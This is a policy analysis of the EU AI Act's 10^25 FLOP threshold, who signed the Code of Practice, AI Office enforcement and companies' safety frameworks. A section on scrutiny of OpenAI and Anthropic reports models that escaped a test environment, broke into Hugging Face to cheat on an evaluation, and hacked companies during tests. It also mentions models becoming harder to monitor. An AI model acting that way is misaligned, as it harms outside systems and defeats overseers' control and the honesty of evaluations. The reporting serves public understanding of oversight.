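In December 2026, Anthropic provided some rare first-hand information. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's results on how well its models predict text, in response to a proposal that AI companies limit their progress according to that measure. Kaplan also stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

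Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added on social media that people tended to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. In many cases the real figure was far below 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article also reported Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Kaplan thought a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

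The statement covers "most" models, so some may have used more compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes training done after the main run. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates, replied that under the statement, Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov's reply to backslashN also shows how little information outsiders have for estimating training compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of its Claude Opus 4 series. To explain a figure four times lower, Nesov changed the assumed number format, chip utilisation and amount of data per parameter. The lower figure also required hardware equivalent to about 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000. Both sets of assumptions had seemed reasonable, but they produced estimates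 ranging from below 10^26 FLOP to well above it.

Anthropic's statement weakens the reasoning behind Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025, though it doesn't directly refute the estimate. Epoch AI had assumed that a larger and newer Claude model would need a similar amount of compute to other companies' next-generation models. Similarly, outsiders who estimate compute from benchmark scores will overestimate it if the company has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch AI recognised this risk and declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

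It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU requires. If not, the figures in its notifications to the Commission could be higher than those Kaplan had in mind. Companies elsewhere could also report different totals for identical models if their governments copied the 10^25 threshold without the EU's counting rules.

### Why the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 matters

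California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their laws on the most advanced models. Kaplan's statement suggests that the difference between the American and European thresholds can matter even for the best models. A leading Claude model trained with, say, 6 × 10^25 FLOP would fall under the EU presumption but below the compute threshold in both states. The difference had appeared to matter mainly for older or weaker models, because the best ones seemed certain to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

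Anthropic did not say that all these models were above 10^25. However, according to 机器之心, the company has called for a threshold of 10^25 in American law since June 2026, which would make little sense if its own leading models were below it. Epoch AI's older estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was above the threshold, at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI's model is far above both thresholds. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore affects companies that train efficiently more than companies that rely on very large training runs, and this difference is weak evidence of whose models are more dangerous.

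### How efficiency changes what the line covers

*Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes several ways to get similar performance from fewer operations, including mixtures of experts, distillation, and changing how a model processes text. Google DeepMind researchers took the last approach with Griffin, which performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

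Efficiency gains compound quickly, so a capability that once required a training run far above a fixed threshold can later become available below it. Nesov guessed that new techniques in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. As an illustration, if an earlier model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could then match it with 10^26. Two more improvements of the same size would reduce the figure to about 1.1 × 10^25, and one more would take it below the EU line.

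Such improvements may help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many techniques bring little benefit in small training runs but much more in large ones. Experiments with small models could therefore underestimate how much compute a company can save near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

When training becomes more efficient, companies may train a better model instead of using less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. The best models may therefore stay above 10^25 FLOP for some time, even as matching the best models of a year or two earlier comes to take less than that.

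How serious this is depends on what the threshold is supposed to identify. The AI Act measures a model against the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects this level to rise over time. A model that equals last year's leader may no longer qualify, so by this standard it matters little if such a model falls below the threshold. But if last year's leader could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a model with the same ability trained with less compute is just as dangerous, even if better models now exist. If that model falls below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it individually.

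Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worried that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, and so release models with more errors. This danger seems smaller in the EU than under a law with a hard cut-off, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP. A developer at the frontier would also risk falling behind competitors that continued training. The incentive to stop early is probably stronger for a company whose model would only just cross the line and whose customers would hardly notice the effect of the extra training.

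As budgets grow, ordinary models increasingly exceed 10^25 FLOP, and their providers can argue that these models are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission judges such arguments by how far the model exceeds the threshold and how well it performs on benchmarks. It does not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, since a model that needs them still poses the risk. With a hundred or more models above the threshold, assessing each case could take considerable work.

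Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many more models or raise their thresholds over time. Kaplan's disclosure makes the second option less attractive. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to deal with fewer ordinary models, but the presumption would also stop applying to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

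## What changes when a developer signs, signs in part or refuses?

Signing the Code of Practice changes how a developer proves that it meets its duties and how the AI Office supervises it. The presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP, the duties themselves and the maximum fines stay the same. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

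### Who has signed?

When the duties began in August 2025, the European Commission listed 26 signatories of the whole Code. The list grew to 28 by April 2026 but fell to 21 by 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It was unchanged in September.

| List | Names | Changes since the previous list |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined; re-inventa appeared and Re-AuditIA disappeared |
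| August and September 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing disappeared |

The European Commission's September list has 16 signatories besides Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI appears separately, as a signatory of one chapter.

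The Commission's list gives no reason for the disappearances. Some companies may have withdrawn. Others may have asked the Commission to remove their names, because it publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees. The Commission may also have removed companies that turned out not to develop general-purpose models, since it had invited "potential" future providers to sign as well. The timing, shortly before enforcement, would fit any of these explanations.

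The shorter list makes little difference to coverage of the largest models. None of the companies no longer listed developed any of the 33 models that Epoch AI considered likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP. The current full signatories developed 21 of those models, and xAI developed two. The other ten came from Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco and three Chinese developers. No Chinese developer has appeared on any of the Commission's lists. These proportions may have changed since mid-2025.

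### What does a signature change?

A company signs the Code by having a senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, complete a form and send it to the AI Office. If the company opts out of a chapter, it cannot use the Code to prove that it meets the duties in that chapter.

A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing these measures with the Code's recommendations. A company that refuses therefore has to know the Code almost as well as a signatory does. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission regarded the voluntary Code as the benchmark for compliance.

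The Commission also supervises signatories differently, concentrating on whether they follow the Code. Other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. These requests can continue throughout a model's life and cover later modifications.

Developers that signed the Code in 2025 got a further benefit that those signing today do not. If they did not implement every commitment at once, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them catch up during the first year. The Commission gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of commitments that could take time. It says this leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when it began to enforce full compliance with fines.

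Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Membership could become more valuable than the reduced paperwork, because members can discuss with the regulator what a vaguely worded commitment requires. A company that refuses to sign cannot join, but it may still have to compare its measures with the Code.

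The three positions differ as follows:

| | Full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 presumption and duty to notify | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Proof for transparency and copyright | The Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Proof for safety and security | The Code | The Code | Other adequate means |
| Requests for information and model access | Possible | Possible, perhaps more often outside the safety chapter | Possible, perhaps more often |
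| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same | The same |

The Code's safety practices can also spread to models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold that normally triggers them. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and does not plan to develop one may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, as long as it tells the AI Office which of its models it will apply the measures to.

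### Why did the full signatories sign?

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A year later, Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Euronews that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Code and would continue to do so. When Anthropic announced its decision to sign, it said that the Code promoted transparency, safety and accountability.

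Google was less enthusiastic. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, quoted Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, as saying that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. Walker was still concerned that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The French developer Mistral AI had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code.

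These companies were deciding how to deal with a law that already applied to them. Signing can be the easier choice for a developer that must meet the duties anyway, even if it dislikes the law, so Google could sign and still think 10^25 is the wrong threshold. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have remained on the Commission's list since August 2025.

### Why did xAI sign only one chapter?

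xAI accepted the chapter that matters only for systemic-risk models and rejected the two that apply to every provider. A company that mainly objected to the 10^25 line or to the safety duties would have done the reverse. xAI said at the time that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

The European Commission answered that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright obligations through alternative adequate means. The same sentence was still on the Commission's website in September 2026, so neither side appears to have changed its position. The AI Office can check xAI's safety work against the Code but needs a separate explanation of how the company documents its models and respects copyright.

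xAI had little to gain by disputing its systemic-risk status, because Grok 4 is probably far above the threshold. The partial signature does suggest that developers may find the safety measures easier to accept than the rules on training data, even though only the safety measures depend on the 10^25 line.

### Why did Meta refuse?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced Meta's refusal to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after it came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also agreed with European companies that the rules would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt businesses that wanted to build on them.

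The European Commission disagrees with Meta about the Code's scope. Its questions and answers say that the Code neither creates nor extends obligations and only helps providers meet those already in the law. The duties in Article 55 are so general that the Commission can see a detailed risk assessment procedure as a reasonable interpretation of them, while Meta can see it as a new obligation. It's therefore hard to say who is right without checking each measure.

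Kaplan's objection is more convincing as a complaint about flexibility. Meta can propose a different method if it thinks a measure is excessive, and the Commission has to consider it. But Meta also takes on the uncertainty it complained about, since it won't know whether its method is adequate until the Commission has assessed it.

Meta remains subject to the 10^25 presumption, and its Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold. If that model was on the EU market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply, whether or not it signs the Code.

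Meta still has not signed the code. In August 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described it as the notable exception among the leading Western developers, and it was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September.

### The separate code on AI-generated content

Meta did sign a different EU code in 2026, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content. That code is meant to help the public recognise AI-generated material, and it concerns Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to mark or label content such as deepfakes. The Code for general-purpose models covers the models themselves.

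The labelling code also has many more signatories. Its first list had more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They signed on the condition that the Commission and the AI Board would find the code adequate. Their signatures are not evidence that the threshold is spreading, because the duties behind the code apply to AI systems and do not depend on whether a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

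Meta's decision to sign shows that it is willing to work with the AI Office. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to cooperate with the Office to keep the approach to compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful". Meta objects to the Code for general-purpose models and, judging by Kaplan's statement, to the broader direction of European AI policy.

### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

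The Commission's enforcement powers apply whether or not a developer signs. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the large American developers. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fines of up to 7% that reports on the AI Act sometimes mention are for other violations.

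The European Commission plans to start with technical discussions with providers, which it calls the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers, including fines, for cases where discussions are not enough. Employees can report possible violations to the Commission through a secure whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider.

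The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models.

The public list of signatories had only 22 names at that point, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received a request were not on it. The Commission did not limit its questions to signatories, but the total alone does not show whether Meta received any.

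Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler concluded that the AI Office expected providers to have used the first year to work out whether their models posed systemic risk, prepare their documentation and appoint a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be following its three chapters in another way.

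Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. This is the clearest practical use of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in enforcement so far. The threshold is the usual test for whether a model falls into the systemic-risk category, and a company in that category could not avoid the extra questions by refusing to sign.

### Why are OpenAI and Anthropic under scrutiny?

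The two companies closest to a formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet so that they could cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

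Foo reported at the end of July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both developers had told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. An official said then that the Commission might follow up more formally. It did so in October, when it sent further requests for information after the AI Office found the documents the companies had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

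In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a spokesperson's explanation that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are central to the safety duties, because a provider that cannot tell what its model is doing will struggle to assess the risks.

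On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, there was no publicly known fine or formal finding against any provider of general-purpose models.

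It's uncertain whether a case would succeed. In October, lawyers questioned whether the AI Act covered the incidents, since both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The research exemption would be harder to invoke if a model involved was already on sale in the EU, because the provider already had duties for it.

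The outcome could matter beyond these two companies because developers test models for customers worldwide in the same facilities. If the Commission can require better containment for those tests, users outside Europe would benefit too. If the exemption applies, some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development could remain outside the EU rules.

### Has refusing to sign made a difference?

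There is no public evidence that the Commission has treated Meta more strictly than the signatories. The warning that developers that refused to sign would face more requests dates from 2025, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. Since then, the Commission has sent its August requests to signatories and other companies at the same time, and its known follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

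Borak mentioned Meta alongside these two companies when describing the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests, but reports on the October questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, or Meta may have received questions that never became public. For other developers deciding whether to sign, the consequences of refusing are still mostly hypothetical.

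Signing hasn't protected OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny either, though it was never supposed to. The Commission promised signatories simpler supervision, and serious incidents give it a reason to look more closely at any provider. A fairer test would compare the routine supervision of a signatory and a refuser with similar models and safety records, but no such comparison is available yet.

### Can the AI Office enforce the rules?

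The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan said the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. On either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August, although other parts of the Office can help.

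The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside expertise. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, supports its work on testing models. The Commission also wants to use specialised AI safety firms. But it competes for experts with the companies it supervises, which can usually pay more.

Because the AI Office has so few staff, its priorities matter. Bertuzzi quoted Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, who feared that the recent incidents would lead the Commission to focus on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to avoid "niche concerns" and work more closely with the officials who regulate online platforms.

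Enforcing the rules against American companies is also politically risky. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the US government could see enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests, as it had when the EU applied its competition rules for digital markets. That might make the Commission hesitate to impose its first large fine, whether or not the company had signed the Code.

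In an open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories called for the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the most demanding rules depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about compute. Without that ability, the AI Office can ask a company whether its model exceeded 10^25 FLOP but has limited means of checking the answer.

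## Do signatories follow the EU measures outside Europe?

Signatories follow the EU measures outside Europe to some extent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each manage the most serious risks of their models through a company-wide policy, and Google's policy contains passages that closely resemble the Code. Customers outside Europe therefore get at least some of the same testing and security. But many of these practices are older than the Code, and a California law with similar requirements took effect in January 2026, so it is hard to tell how many of them are due to the EU. All three companies judge how dangerous a model is by its capabilities, not by the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

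### What the safety chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments cover a model from development until its withdrawal from the market. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a signatory first writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

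For every covered model, the signatory has to examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the company defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

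The 10^25 FLOP threshold normally determines which models must go through this process, but the safeguards depend on what each model can do.

The company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, what would change that judgement, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model will replace the current one within a month.

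Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, that a signatory should also have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. After release, outside researchers should have free access to the strongest version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not punish them for publishing their findings, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

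The security measures must protect the model against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

The company must send the AI Office a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must also decide who is responsible for managing risks at each level, from its board to its technical teams, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

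The experts who led the drafting wanted other countries to adopt the chapter's measures and called it a possible starting point for global standards. In the same statement, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover far more companies than the 5 to 15 they had in mind, and urged the Commission to consider updating it.

### What the companies' own frameworks contain

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. This second document names both the Code and California's law.

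The second framework covers models that fall under either law, so its scope depends on the legal compute thresholds, unlike that of the older *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second framework, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current law.

Some parts of OpenAI's legal framework apply only to Europe. OpenAI Ireland is the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees the risks "for EU purposes". A separate American company is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but only for models subject to the AI Act.

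Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates back to September 2023, from a newer Frontier Compliance Framework that deals with legal requirements. Anthropic introduced the newer framework as covering California's law "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the Code. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, described both companies' additional frameworks as intended to meet the Californian and EU rules.

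Google uses a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which mentions neither the Code nor a compute threshold. Its main triggers are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low or moderate resources enough help with a chemical or biological attack to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.

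| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety policy | Preparedness Framework, since 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023 | Frontier Safety Framework, since 2024 |
| Separate framework for legal duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where it applies | Company-wide, with some EU-only reporting and oversight | Company-wide | Company-wide |
| Mentions the Code | In the legal framework | Not in the announcement of the legal framework | No |
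| What triggers safeguards | Capabilities | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Role of 10^25 FLOP | Helps decide which models the legal framework covers | None in the announcement | None |
| Main changes after July 2025 | Legal framework in May 2026 | Legal framework by January 2026; five new versions of the main policy in 2026 | Harmful manipulation added in September 2025; stronger security in April 2026 |

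EU measures can spread more easily when a company has one framework instead of two. If Google changes its only framework to satisfy the AI Office, the change applies to its models everywhere by default. OpenAI, which has two, can put the same change in its legal framework and limit it to models covered by EU law. It could also remove the change more easily than Google could if the EU relaxed its rules.

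There is less evidence about Microsoft and xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists both among the twelve companies with published safety policies. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies with the Code's measures, dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Code came out. The EU may therefore have influenced the framework, but the date alone does not show that it did.

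The same comparison, from November 2025, lists OpenAI's April 2025 policy and Anthropic's May 2025 policy as current. Neither company had replaced its main policy in the four months after the Code's publication. They may still have given the AI Office other documents, because signatories must share their full frameworks with the Office but do not always have to publish them.

### How OpenAI describes its own compliance

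Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework".

However, most of the examples are older than the Code. OpenAI says that for years it has tested models before release, published "system cards" (public reports on a model's abilities and risks) and brought in outside experts to look for weaknesses. Its *Preparedness Framework* has been in place since 2023. The company presents its legal framework as building on that work and explaining how its practices match the new rules.

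None of the safety practices OpenAI lists is limited to European customers. One of the few measures specific to Europe that it mentions is a programme from May 2026 that gives advanced cybersecurity models to EU authorities, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. This is an extra service for Europe and has little to do with whether other regions receive the Code's protections.

The statement therefore supports the claim that OpenAI follows similar safety practices worldwide, but gives little reason to credit the EU for them. It mentions no test or safeguard that OpenAI introduced because of the Code. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting its practices as already matching the Code, because this makes the company look responsible and helps it argue that regulators do not need to ask for much more.

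### Most of the basic practices came first

Having a safety policy is poor evidence that the EU has influenced a company. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, almost two years before the final Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Of the twelve that had published one by December 2025, according to METR, five had not signed the Code: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and Nvidia.

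Company practice also influenced the Code. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it said that the required frameworks built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The large developers were familiar with defining dangerous capabilities, testing for them and adding safeguards before the EU made this process part of the Code.

Even the Model Report has a precedent in system cards, which companies write for the public. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies have to give the AI Office. This slightly overstates the similarity, because a Model Report also has to include information that would be very interesting to a competitor, such as the company's development plans.

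CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, took a different view of the chapter as a whole, concluding that the Code's minimum standard went "far beyond current industry practices". Both CSET and Anthropic can be right if the companies already had the general process but the Code made it stricter, with fixed deadlines, regular updates and access for outsiders. These details are therefore more likely to show EU influence than the existence of a framework is.

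### Was it the EU or California?

California's law complicates the comparison because it also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The two sets of rules overlap so much that METR (2025) published a sample framework for both, marking which set each passage came from. A company that starts publishing more about its risks in 2026 could be responding to either or both.

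California's law also partly reflects what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more modest state proposals, which mirrored industry practice, had become law, while the stricter ones had failed. Anthropic supported California's law partly because it would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their existing commitments, which a law can do without introducing any new practices.

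The wording of OpenAI's legal framework shows the influence of both the Code and California's law. Its description of cyber risks contains the same list of examples as the Code: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Its definition of loss of control starts with language close to the Code's, then adds conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kodama and Chen show that those four crimes also appear in California's law.

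### Harmful manipulation as a test

Harmful manipulation is a better test for separating the Code's influence from California's. Kodama and Chen's comparison shows that the Code requires signatories to manage this risk, while California's list omits it. The Code's other three risks have close equivalents in California.

Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, ten weeks after the Code came out and three months before California's law took effect. OpenAI included the risk in its legal framework in May 2026. Both companies call their approach exploratory, and OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. A company might well have waited for better research before adding such a risk to a formal framework, and the EU's requirement is a plausible reason why these two did not.

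This is still not proof. In an announcement quoted by the consultancy Winsome Marketing, Google gave other reasons for its update, including lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. Google may also have been concerned about manipulation for some time. Anthropic also signed the Code, but did not list manipulation as a risk when it announced its legal framework.

### What Google's text suggests

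Google's framework shows the clearest signs of EU influence, though it never mentions the Code. Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The Code sets the same conditions in almost the same words. Both also divide the review into two parts, one on whether the framework is suitable and one on whether the company has followed it.

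Google also defines its frontier models as models that are trained on a large data set, are generally capable, can do a wide range of tasks and have "high-impact capabilities". This combines the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model with its test for systemic risk. Google probably did not choose all of this wording independently.

A company can adopt similar wording without changing what it does. Google may have rewritten its description of an existing review process so that the AI Office could recognise the process. According to an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the clearer structure made it easier to see how Google puts some of its regulatory obligations into practice.

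The security changes of April 2026 are more substantial. For models that reach its misuse levels, Google previously recommended Security Level 2, from a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. It now recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These protections include background checks, special teams for insider risks and simulated attacks by skilled opponents.

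The Code requires signatories to protect their models against the same two groups. California's law requires a company to describe its security practices and follow them, but sets no such minimum. Google also made the change less than four months before EU enforcement began. This is probably the best public evidence that the EU has helped to strengthen a measure that protects people worldwide. However, growing concern about insider threats at AI companies, noted in the analysis of Google's framework, gave Google another reason to act.

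### The same action can have several causes

Observers can easily give the EU too much credit when a developer's actions match the Code, as Anthropic's may have when it released its Mythos model. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the Code suggests measures such as staged access and vetted users, and said this was "exactly what Anthropic appears to be doing". That doesn't show that Anthropic acted because of the Code. A developer might restrict a model that is good at finding security flaws for fear of cyberattacks, lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

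A company can also propose something close to EU law without mentioning it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what Amodei described was already binding in the EU, but that his post did not mention Europe. Amodei's proposal went further than the Code in one respect, by giving evaluators desks and company laptops.

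Public statements are unreliable evidence either that a company follows the EU measures outside Europe or that it doesn't. A company may emphasise EU rules when speaking to European officials and leave them out when speaking to US officials, with whom support for European regulation could be a disadvantage.

### What reaches users outside Europe?

Testing and model security are hard to limit to Europe, so they are the measures most likely to benefit everyone. Google has also published a detailed safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that people outside Europe can read. In it, Google DeepMind explains how it identified scenarios in which the model could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon.

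It is less certain whether safeguards are the same outside Europe. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't provide for weaker filters there, but they also don't commit the companies to identical protection everywhere. Both allow the company to adjust its safeguards to the way it releases a model.

Companies' reports to the AI Office mostly remain unpublished. The Code requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets the company remove sensitive information.

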